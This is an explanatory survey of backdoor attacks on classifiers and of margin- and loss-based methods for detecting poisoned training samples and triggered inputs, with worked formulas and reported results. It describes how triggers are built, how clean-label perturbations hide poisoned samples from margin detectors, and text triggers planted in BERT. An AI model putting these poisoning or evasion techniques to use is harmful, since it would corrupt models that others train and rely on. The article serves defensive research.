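# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training samples and test-time triggers from their classification margins

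## What are backdoors and classification margins?

A backdoor (or Trojan) is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the output that the attacker chose. Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the model's training data. One way to detect those examples, or triggers in test inputs, is to examine the classification margin, which is the amount by which one class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes.

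In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the best-known example, a classifier for US street signs that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on signs without stickers fell by less than 1%. They were concerned with customers who pay somebody else to train a model and accept it if it is accurate on held-out images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model and can only add samples to the training set. About 50 poisoned samples in a set of some 600,000 face images gave the attack a success rate of over 90%. They also showed that the trigger can be a physical object, such as a pair of reading glasses that makes the system identify any wearer as one chosen person.

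### One attack from start to finish

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran one of the simplest backdoor attacks. They took 8,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. At a poisoning rate of 5%, they randomly picked about 400 images of digits other than 0, put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed their labels to 0. Zero is the target class, and the other nine digits are the source classes.

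They then trained several standard classifiers in the ordinary way and tested each one on clean images and on images of the digits 1 to 9 with the square stamped on. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, got 90.05% of clean test images right when trained without poisoning and 90.10% when trained with it. But the poisoned model assigned 98.56% of the stamped images to class 0. The share of triggered inputs that end up in the target class is called the attack success rate, and it was 100% for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

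For comparison, they also tried a cruder poisoning, giving 5% of the images random wrong labels and no trigger. Logistic regression's accuracy then dropped to 87.65%, because random wrong labels conflict with what the model learns from the other digits. The backdoor's wrong labels are consistent and always appear with the same white square, so the model can learn them with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Checking accuracy on clean data will therefore miss the backdoor.

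### Types of trigger

Attackers have found patterns that are harder to see than a white square. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the three classical kinds of backdoor pattern. Let x be the original image and let ⊙ denote pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

- Patch: (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u. The mask m is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern u replaces the image in that spot.
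- Faint additive pattern: x + v, cut back to the legal range of pixel values. Here v is tiny and may cover the whole image, for instance as a chessboard of barely visible brightness changes.
- Blend: (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u. With α = 0.1, the result inside the mask is nine parts image and one part pattern.

A warp trigger bends the image without adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random shifts on a 4 × 4 grid, interpolates them smoothly to every pixel, and applies the same slight distortion to every poisoned image. People asked to tell altered images from clean ones missed 38.6% of the warped images, compared with at most 8.7% for each of four older triggers.

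Nguyen and Tran had already abandoned the single shared pattern in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), where they train a second network, a generator, to draw a different trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image is meant to have no effect on others, and usually has none. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier assigned 99.32% of images with their own trigger to the target class and correctly classified 88.16% of images with a trigger made for a different image. As published, both the warp attack and this input-specific attack assume that the attacker runs the training, which gives much more control than adding a few images to a dataset.

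### Attacks with correct labels

These attacks normally rely on false labels, which can help reveal the poisoned samples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the worst 300, where a person checking them would immediately see that the labels were wrong.

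A clean-label attack avoids this. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. When Turner and colleagues tried this without altering the images further, attack success exceeded 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. The model could recognise a bird from its natural features without relying on the corner pattern. So they first made the images harder to classify, either by shifting them towards another class with an image-generating network or by adding a small adversarial perturbation (a change computed to mislead a classifier), and then added the trigger. This made the trigger easier to learn than the natural features.

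In some settings, attackers can only use correctly labelled samples. Malware detectors need regular retraining on newly collected programs, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) points out that outsiders can get samples into those collections but have no control over the labels. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the great majority of the defences had been tested only against attacks with false labels, and that over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10. The success rates reported in this literature should therefore be treated with some caution.

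### Logits and margins

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes:

margin(x, y) = z_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x)

A model with three classes might give a photograph of a dog logits of 2 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for bird. The next part explains the quantities in the last two columns of the table.

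| Class | Logit | Margin | Probability | Loss if this is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0.047 | 3.07 |
| Dog | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.936 | 0.07 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.017 | 4.07 |

Which of these margins to use depends on what the defender knows. Every example in a training set has a given label, and the margin for that label can be negative. If the photograph is labelled "cat", its margin is −3, which means that the model scores another class higher than "cat". Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use this to find labelling mistakes. When a bird is labelled "dog", training on that example pushes the model towards "dog", while training on the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". The correctly labelled birds have the stronger effect for most of training, so the margin stays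 below zero during that time.

A new input has no label, so its margin is computed using the predicted class instead. That class has the highest logit by definition, so the margin is never negative (it is zero in a tie). Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019), in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, plotted both versions for the same held-out CIFAR-10 images, and the histogram extends below zero only when the true labels are used. Once a model is in use, a detector can therefore rely only on the size of the margin. Size may be enough, because a model that has learned a trigger often gives inputs that contain it an abnormally large margin.

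### How margin relates to probability and loss

Many papers on poisoned data use loss or confidence and never mention margins, but the quantities are closely related. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so an example's label y gets probability p_y = e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k). The example's cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and training lowers the average loss.

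With two classes, the probability simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which gives

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of −3 gives a loss of 3.05, a margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and a margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05. The loss always falls as the margin rises, so each can be calculated from the other.

With more classes the link loosens a little. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a work on guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data, has the exact relation:

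log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) = z_y − log Σ over k ≠ y of e^(z_k)

The last term is a smooth version of the maximum. With K classes, it exceeds the largest rival logit by at most log(K − 1), so the log-odds on the left-hand side are below the margin by at most 0.7 with three classes and 2.2 with ten. Two images whose margins differ by less than this bound can therefore rank differently by margin and by loss. The dog photograph has margin 3 and loss 0.066, while an image with logits 5, 1.8 and 1.8 has a larger margin, 3.2, but also a larger loss, 0.078, because it has two strong rivals.

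For any number of classes, an example with a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) must have a positive margin. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) includes a short proof. If some rival's logit is at least as high as the label's logit z_y, the sum in the softmax is at least twice e^(z_y), so the label's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least log 2. However, a positive margin does not guarantee a loss below log 2. If the label has a probability of 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, the prediction is right but the loss is 0.92.

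### Why logits still differ when probabilities do not

Although loss and margin are nearly the same, logits are still useful because probabilities cannot exceed 1. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves, for linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, that training with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero while the gap between the label's logit and every other logit grows without limit. Deep networks, though not linear, can also finish training with nearly every example at a probability close to 1.

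In a two-class model, images with margins of 20 and 40 have probabilities that fall short of 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, but their logits still differ. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, call this the masking effect of softmax. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways, each time until the network classified it as "radio" with a probability of 1, and the three sets of logits were vastly different. The paper is about adversarial examples, which fool a model that nobody has poisoned, but the arithmetic is the same for triggers.

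Even without rounding, the choice of scale matters to any method that averages scores or fits a curve to them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows that probabilities and losses have skewed distributions, while log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. For an attack that judged each example against its own baseline, switching from loss to log-odds raised the share of training members found from 1.3% to 4.7%, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%. The switch had almost no effect on an attack that used one threshold for all examples (0.0% to 0.1%), as expected, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the examples. When the logits are available, the paper recommends the plain margin because it is simpler to compute.

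Ozbulak and colleagues found that typical logits differ between datasets, between network designs and even between classes of one model. We can therefore judge whether a margin of 20 is suspicious only by comparing it with the margins the same model gives comparable clean inputs.

### Two detection tasks and their errors

A defender who wants to clean a training set has the labels, is under no time pressure, and controls the training run, so they can record every example's logits throughout training or retrain under different conditions. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) works in this setting, using a technique called confusion training that sets up the training so that poisoned samples stand out.

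Screening inputs in use is a poorer position. The defender has a finished model and one new input, with no label and no record of the training, and often has to decide on the spot. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, make a second copy of the network, cap its internal activations so that margins cannot grow too large, and look for inputs on which the original and the capped copy differ. (Testing a whole model for a backdoor, with no suspicious sample in hand, is a separate problem.)

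For both tasks, the detector gives each sample a score and flags those beyond some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned or triggered samples flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples flagged. A looser threshold raises both, so neither rate means much alone. Both rates also depend heavily on the trigger. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering, an older method that groups training samples by the network's internal activity, caught 97.8% of samples with a BadNets patch at a false positive rate of 2.8%. For samples with WaNet's warps, it caught 23.1% at a false positive rate of 10.6%.

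Even the good pair of rates needs careful interpretation, because clean samples are much more common than poisoned ones. In a training set of 50,000 images of which 500 carry the patch, those rates would mean 489 correct flags and 1,386 false ones. Someone cleaning a dataset can discard all 1,875 flagged images with little loss. But if perhaps one in a million inputs to a deployed classifier carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 2.8% would produce about 28,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

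## Why would a trigger enlarge the margin?

The main explanation, given by Wang and colleagues in *MM-BD* (2022), is that the model overfits to the trigger, responding to it much more strongly than it needs to. The trigger looks the same in every poisoned sample, but the natural features of a class vary widely. Images of birds, for example, differ in species, angle, distance and lighting. A classifier therefore has to recognise birds from many features, each present in only some of the images, but it can recognise poisoned samples from the trigger alone.

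The trigger is easy to learn because it is the same in every poisoned sample. From only a few such samples, the model can learn it firmly enough to override the natural features of the source class. Wang and colleagues argue that training on the repeated trigger also makes the neurons that raise the target class's logit respond to it with abnormally large activations, and lowers the logits of all the other classes. Both effects widen the margin.

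Wang and colleagues looked for the two effects in a pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one with a backdoor that made it label images of one class as "deer" when a single pixel was brighter than normal. For each classifier, they started from random pixels and adjusted them to make the "deer" logit as high as possible. The other nine logits ended up clearly lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one, although the researchers had optimized only the "deer" logit. They consider this suppression more important than the boost to the target class, which may be too small to look unusual by itself. The comparison used only two models and artificial inputs, so it illustrates the effects more than it tests them.

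The argument also assumes that the trigger is more uniform than any natural feature, which isn't always true. If nearly all images of a class share some feature, the model can overfit that feature in the same way. Wang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and say it is hard to tell from a planted one. A class with far more training samples than the others can cause similar overfitting. Triggers that differ from image to image, such as those produced by Nguyen and Tran's generator, seem to violate the assumption, but Wang and colleagues reply that such triggers still resemble one another in the network's internal representation.

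### A two-dimensional example

Wang and colleagues illustrated the argument with points in a plane. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes and spread each class over many small clusters to imitate the variety of natural features. They then made two versions of this training set, adding 10 poisoned points labelled as class 3 to one and 100 to the other, and trained a network with three hidden layers on each. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100.

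In two dimensions, one can plot the margin of each class at every input. In both networks, the margin of class 3 had an abnormally high peak compared with those of classes 1 and 2, even though the 10 poisoned points made up less than 1% of their training set. The peak stood out more with 100 poisoned points, and margins measured on image classifiers also grow with the number of poisoned samples.

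The height of the peak is the maximum margin, which Wang and colleagues used to build a detector for whole models. The peak can occur away from any training sample. A defender judging one sample needs the margin at that sample, which may be much lower.

### A bound for linear models

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which the logit of class c is w_c · x, a weighted sum of the pixel values. They assume every training sample has a margin of at least τ for its given label. They then consider a clean image x from source class s and a poisoned copy x + v, which carries the additive trigger v and the label of target class t.

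The poisoned copy has a margin of at least τ for the target class, so its target logit must exceed its source logit by at least τ:

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

The clean image has a margin of at least τ for the source class:

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that involves x:

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The left-hand side, which we can call the trigger's push, is the amount by which the trigger alone favours the target class over the source class. It must be at least 2τ because the trigger has to overcome a lead of τ for the source class and then create a lead of τ for the target class. The derivation applies the margin assumption to both the original and the poisoned image. If the attacker replaced the original with the poisoned copy in the training set, the second inequality holds only if the model has learned the source class well enough from other images.

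The bound compares the target class with only one source class, while a margin compares it with every other class. Suppose τ is 4 and the attacker poisons only cat images, with "dog" as the target class. The numbers below satisfy all the assumptions.

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Bird logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat image | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Change due to the trigger | 0 | +9 | +8 |
| Cat image with the trigger | 5 | 9 | 5 |

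The clean image has a margin of 5 for "cat", and the poisoned copy has a margin of 4 for "dog". For the trigger alone, the "dog" score is 9 higher than the "cat" score, which is more than 2τ, but only 1 higher than the "bird" score, so the margin is 1. To get a margin of 2τ for the trigger alone, the attacker would have to poison images from every non-target class, so that the derivation applies to each rival.

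Even then, 2τ is only a lower bound for the target class. The lower bound for clean classes is τ, but the derivation allows a clean class to have a maximum margin far above 2τ. The bound therefore makes an unusually high maximum margin for the target class plausible but doesn't prove it.

Much of this carries over to deep networks. In any classifier, if the clean image favours the source class over the target class by at least τ, and the triggered copy favours the target class over the source class by at least τ, the trigger has shifted the gap between the two logits by at least 2τ. But in a deep network, the same trigger can shift the gap by different amounts for different images. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) estimate the shift from the slope of the logits at the clean image. This approximation suits faint triggers better than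 patches that replace whole pixels.

They also capped the network's activations, choosing the caps to hold down the maximum margins while preserving the logits of clean images. This tests the overfitting argument, because the caps should disable a trigger that works through abnormally large activations. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets patch, the caps reduced the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.4%. The caps did less against a faint chessboard pattern, where average attack success fell from 99.3% to 26.2% and varied greatly between attacks. Wang and colleagues had already suggested in *MM-BD* that the chessboard changes each pixel so little that the network probably detects it through many neurons, each only moderately more active than usual. Abnormally large activations therefore seem to explain some triggers much better than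 others.

### What the bound means for a single sample

A poisoned sample contains both the trigger and an image of the source class, so part of the push goes into cancelling the evidence for the source class. Let the lead be the amount by which the clean image favours its source class over the target class. In a linear model with two classes,

margin of the poisoned sample = push − lead

With more than two classes, the margin can be smaller than this, because a third class may have the second-highest score. We can count only on the poisoned sample having a margin of at least τ, as we assumed at the start, and every clean training sample has the same minimum.

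The cat image in the table has a lead of 5, and τ is 4, so the push must be at least 9. A push of exactly 9 gives the poisoned sample a margin of 4, which is unremarkable. If training produces a push of 15 instead, the margin is 10, which might stand out.

An attacker normally poisons many images with different leads. Suppose the leads range from 4 to 12. In a linear model, the same push has to work for all the images, including the one with a lead of 12, so it must be at least 16. At a push of 16, the image with a lead of 12 has a margin of 4 after poisoning, and the image with a lead of 4 has a margin of 12. The poisoned samples then have margins between 4 and 12, the same range that the source images had when they were clean. The order is reversed, so the least typical source images now have the largest margins.

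A detector that examines single samples therefore depends on the trigger's push being larger than the training labels require. The overfitting argument gives a reason to expect a larger push, but the linear bound does not prove there is one.

### Clean-label attacks

The derivation fails for a clean-label attack because the poisoned images already belong to the target class, so their natural features can provide the whole margin. If those features favour the target class by 5 and τ is 4, the training sample meets the requirement without any push from the trigger. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues getting only weak backdoors before they made the images harder to classify.

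Suppose an adversarial perturbation changes the image so that its natural features favour a rival class by 3. For the model to reach a margin of 4, the trigger must then contribute at least 7, unless the model uses other evidence for the label.

In this simple model, the perturbation that makes the attack work can also make its training samples less conspicuous to a detector. To divert a new image with a lead of 5, the trigger needs a push of more than 5. If the attack achieved this push without the perturbation, a poisoned training image that naturally favours the target class by 5 would have a margin above 10, because the push adds to the natural evidence. With the perturbation, the natural evidence is −3, and a push of 7 leaves an ordinary margin of 4.

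### How trigger strength affects the margin

The attacker can also vary the strength of the trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* for regularised generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. These models compute a linear score, and regularisation penalises large weights during training.

The theory assumes two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose samples form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from the −1 class, adds αv to each sample and changes its label to +1. Here v is a unit vector and α is the strength of the trigger. The theory also assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, and that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes.

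If θ is the vector of learned weights, the average margin of samples poisoned in this way is

α(θ · v) − θ · μ

The margin is again a push minus a lead. For the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), Flynn and colleagues prove that the average margin grows at most in proportion to log α once the trigger is very strong. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 then adds no more to this upper limit than raising it from 10 to 100. Once the poisoned samples have a large margin, their loss is close to zero, and a larger margin would barely reduce it. The weight on the trigger, θ · v, therefore shrinks towards zero as α grows, at least as fast as log α / α.

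For the squared loss, ½(1 − margin)², they derive an approximate formula for the weight:

θ · v ≈ Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C do not depend on α. The weight increases until α reaches √(B/C) and then decreases. Together with the formula for θ · μ, this implies that the average margin of the poisoned samples approaches 1 as the trigger gets stronger. The squared loss is zero at a margin of 1, so the margin cannot grow without bound under this loss.

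A trigger that is too strong in training can therefore weaken the attack. In use, the attacker often has to keep the trigger small, like a sticker on a stop sign, so its push toward the target class is a fixed strength multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the training trigger gets stronger. The attack success rate peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the samples poisoned by a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in a corner. A defender can therefore find large margins on poisoned training samples even when triggered inputs have small ones or don't reach the target class at all.

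Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, in the theory and in ResNet-18. Poisoned samples that are easy to classify shift the weights less from where the clean data alone would put them. In the theory, the gain disappears when the samples far outnumber the features.

One result supports the overfitting argument. For the squared loss and a given trigger strength, the model puts the most weight on a trigger that points in the direction along which the clean data vary least, because the clean samples contain little in that direction to counteract it. Adding more poisoned samples (a larger φ) increases the weight on a weak trigger but decreases it on a strong one, so the difference that Wang and colleagues saw between 10 and 100 poisoned points need not appear with every trigger.

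### A backdoor from one poisoned sample

The overfitting argument starts from repetition, but a backdoor does not require any. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), revised in 2026, proves that one poisoned sample can be enough. Its simplest theorem concerns a two-class linear classifier that assigns an input x to class +1 if the score f · x is positive. Training minimises

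½‖f‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

The hinge loss of a sample with label y is max(0, 1 − y f · x), so it is zero when the score f · x has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The attacker knows the training method, the constant C, the number of samples n, a bound R on the length of the clean sample vectors and a bound B on the size of the scores, but does not need to know any individual training sample.

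The attacker picks a random direction and plants one sample x_p of length r along it, with the label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is very likely to be almost perpendicular to every clean sample. The proof then works by contradiction:

- Suppose that the best classifier gives x_p a score below 1. The hinge loss of x_p then still pulls the weights towards x_p, with a strength of Cr² measured along x_p.
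- The penalty on the weights pulls the other way with a strength below 1, and the clean samples with a strength of at most CncRr. Here c is a small number that bounds the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean sample.
- If r is large enough, Cr² exceeds the other two together. Changing the weights would then lower the total, so the classifier was not the best one after all.

The score of x_p must therefore be at least 1, but it need not be higher. Suppose the attacker knows a direction that the clean data do not use, such as a pixel that is always black. A trigger of any length above 1/√C in that direction is then enough, and the score of x_p is exactly 1, because a higher score would increase the penalty on the weights without reducing the hinge loss. Any sample needs a score of at least 1 for a hinge loss of zero, so the margin of the poisoned sample does not reveal the backdoor.

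The attack works because the trigger is much stronger at test time than in training. The attacker adds B times x_p to an input. The input's own score is at worst −B, and the trigger adds at least B, so the total cannot be negative. Since B has to cover the worst case, most inputs end up well past the boundary. With B = 10, for instance, an input that scored −2 now scores at least 8. Triggered inputs can therefore have large margins even though the poisoned training sample has a small one. The reverse can happen with the strong training triggers that Flynn and colleagues studied.

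The proofs for neural networks follow the same plan under narrower conditions. They cover ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The networks must have very wide layers and no bias terms (constants added at each neuron), and training must change the random starting weights only slightly. With the squared loss, the output for the poisoned sample eventually approaches or exceeds its label value of 1. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by 10 also multiplies the output by 10, so the attacker can again increase the output by amplifying the trigger at test time.

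In experiments on five classification datasets, one poisoned sample was enough to make the models assign every triggered test input to the attacker's class. For a network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals, the poisoned sample's norm was no larger than the largest norm among the clean images. The trigger added at test time had about four times that largest clean norm. The experiments did not include any detectors, but a defender could probably catch the triggered inputs by their norm alone.

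## What do margins from an ordinary training run reveal about poisoned examples?

The simplest test needs only a normal training run. The defender trains a classifier on the whole suspect dataset, computes each example's margin for its given label, and compares the margins of examples that share a label. The defender then flags the examples whose margins lie furthest from the rest as possibly poisoned.

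Comparing margins within a class helps for two reasons. First, typical logits differ between classes, so an ordinary margin for trucks may be extreme for cats. Second, an attack with false labels puts all its poisoned samples in one class, where they make up a larger share of the images. If an attacker relabels 500 images in a dataset of 50,000 with ten equal classes, the poisoned images are 1% of the dataset but about 9% of the target class.

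Poisoned examples can have very low or very high margins, depending on how well the model has learned the trigger. Low margins occur when a label is hard to fit, as with labelling mistakes and correctly labelled but unusual images. Until the model learns the trigger, a poisoned cat image labelled "dog" can also have a low margin, because it is effectively a labelling mistake. Once the model has learned the trigger firmly, the same image may have a margin as high as those of the most typical clean dog images.

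In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by a blended trigger, then ranked the images by a loss that depends only on the probability of the given label. Most of the images with the lowest loss were poisoned, but some clean images had losses just as low. They conclude that no fixed threshold can precisely separate the poisoned images from the clean ones in such a dataset, and they use the ranking only to start a method that alters the training.

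### Margin p-values

Kesidis and colleagues propose a common scale for margins from different models and classes. For each class, they fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to the logarithms of the margins of clean training samples. If component i has weight w_i, mean m_i and standard deviation σ_i, a sample with margin μ gets the p-value

p = Σ w_i × [1 − F(|log μ − m_i| / σ_i)]

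where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a class needs only one component, with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Margin | Log-margin | Standard deviations from the mean | p-value from the formula | Share of samples with a smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | −2.61 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 7.4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.00 | +1.99 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

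The last two columns differ for large margins. Kesidis and colleagues want to detect abnormally small margins, and they describe the p-value as the probability that a random sample has a smaller margin, which is the last column. But their printed formula contains an absolute value, so it gives a low p-value for both very small and very large margins. They were concerned with adversarial inputs, which often land just across a class boundary, and they did not test the p-value on poisoned data. The printed formula is more useful for backdoors because it also flags large margins.

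A negative margin has no logarithm, so the defender must separately handle examples that the model misclassifies. False alarms are also inevitable. If one bell curve fits the clean data well, a cutoff of 0.01 flags 1% of clean samples at each end of the curve, or about 1,000 images in total for a clean dataset of 50,000.

A more serious difficulty is that a defender cleaning a dataset may have no clean samples to fit the mixture to. Suppose the defender fits it to the suspect class, and the poisoned 9% form a tight component at very large margins. A poisoned sample in the middle of that component gets a p-value of about 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is high enough to avoid being flagged. With a mixture fitted to clean data, its p-value would have been close to zero. The defender could treat any small, separate component as suspicious, but a group of very similar clean images might produce one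 too.

### Fast and slow learning

The result also depends on when the defender measures the margins. A deep network can eventually fit even random labels, which gives mislabelled examples positive margins too. Pleiss and colleagues therefore average each example's margin over the epochs (passes through the training data) and stop before the first planned cut in the learning rate, when the network has not yet memorised the hard cases:

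area under the margin = (1/T) × Σ over epochs t of margin_t

The tests used datasets in which 40% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the average margins ranged from −4 to 2, and most of the negative ones belonged to mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative average margins, so zero would be a poor cutoff.

One way to find a better cutoff is to move some training images into an invented extra class. The network can fit those labels only by memorising them. Any other example counts as mislabelled if its average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile for these images. This works better for random labelling mistakes than for backdoors, because a shared trigger can raise the margins of poisoned samples well above those of the invented class.

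Many defences assume that poisoned samples have unusually large margins early in training. The best known is Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021). *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes it as isolating samples with low loss in the first epochs and later making the model unlearn them. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) objects that the observation behind it holds mainly early in training and that the original work did not consider different types of attack.

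Whether poisoned images have a lower or higher loss than clean images depends on the type of attack. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that CIFAR-10 images with a simple white square had a lower loss than clean images throughout training. With a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one source class, the poisoned images often had the higher loss. To build such a backdoor, the attacker also adds "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so the model cannot rely on the trigger alone.

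Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, needs only 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. Gao and colleagues found that these images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout 400 epochs. But in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that the loss was higher only until epoch 10, then lower. The two groups used different networks and batch sizes, so the trigger alone does not determine how quickly a model learns poisoned samples. The poisoning rate also matters, as Alex and colleagues report that images blended with random noise are harder to learn than clean images when there are few of them, and easier when there are many.

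They also tested a defence that removes only high-margin images. They planted seven attacks in CIFAR-10 at once, together poisoning about 8% of the images, then removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss after a short training run. After retraining on the rest, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 81.1% without any defence. The success rate fell to 5.0% for Narcissus and 14.9% for an attack on the image's frequency components, but the patch still succeeded 94.0% of the time.

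### Using the largest margins as seeds

Even if a ranking cannot find every poisoned sample, its top few entries may be reliable. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, built a two-step method for text on this idea. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the suspect data for three epochs and scored each example by the average over epochs of

1 / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the given label. With two classes, this expression equals 1 + e^margin, so a single epoch with a very large margin dominates the average. Consider two examples:

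| Margins in epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Average probability | Average of 1 / (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.993 | 149 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 0.954 | 1,015 |

The plain average ranks the first example higher because the second had low probabilities early in training. But the score used in *SEEP* is much higher for the second example, because it gives probabilities very close to 1 far more weight than those that are merely high.

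He and colleagues take the top 1% as seeds. They then add each seed's five nearest neighbours in the network's final hidden layer, where poisoned samples tend to lie close together. They repeat the search from the enlarged set until the new samples lie in a region where the seeds are sparse.

The experiments used four kinds of trigger: rare words such as "cf", an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and a pattern of synonym replacements. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set. The table shows averages over the four triggers.

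| Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 97.59% | 2.95% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 98.28% | 5.94% |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.74% | 13.38% |
| QNLI (questions paired with sentences) | 99.54% | 0.38% |

He and colleagues also discarded the same number of samples using the margin ranking alone, without the neighbour search. For the inserted sentence on SST-2, this worked almost as well, leaving an attack success rate of 4.1% after retraining, against 2.3% for the full method. For the synonym trigger, it left 95.6%, against 29.4%. (The full method did better than 29.4% suggests, because even a model trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to 22.4% of the synonym-triggered inputs.) They suggest that the model needs longer to connect the synonyms with the target class, so many of the poisoned samples do not reach a high average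 within three epochs.

The search also depends on clean seeds being rare, since each one brings in clean neighbours. When He and colleagues picked the seeds by average probability instead, the false positive rate for the synonym trigger rose from 5.73% to 46.26% on SST-2 and from 0.50% to 87.93% on QNLI. The samples with the largest margins were therefore good starting points, but much of the detection of the harder trigger depended on the network's internal features.

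### Comparing loss curves with clean examples

*SEEP* still assumes that at least some poisoned samples have unusually large margins. Alex and colleagues drop that assumption in a method called BaDLoss, which looks for any unusual course of training, fast or slow. It works as follows:

1. The defender includes 250 examples known to be clean in the training set.
2. The defender trains for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records every example's loss after each epoch. On CIFAR-10 this gives each example a curve of up to 30 values.
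3. Each example gets a score based on the distance between its curve and the 50 most similar clean curves.
4. The defender discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Against the seven simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 81.1% to 8.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, where 0.28% of the 1.2 million images were poisoned, it reduced the average attack success rate from 88.6% to 15.6%. One of the five ImageNet attacks still succeeded 46% of the time.

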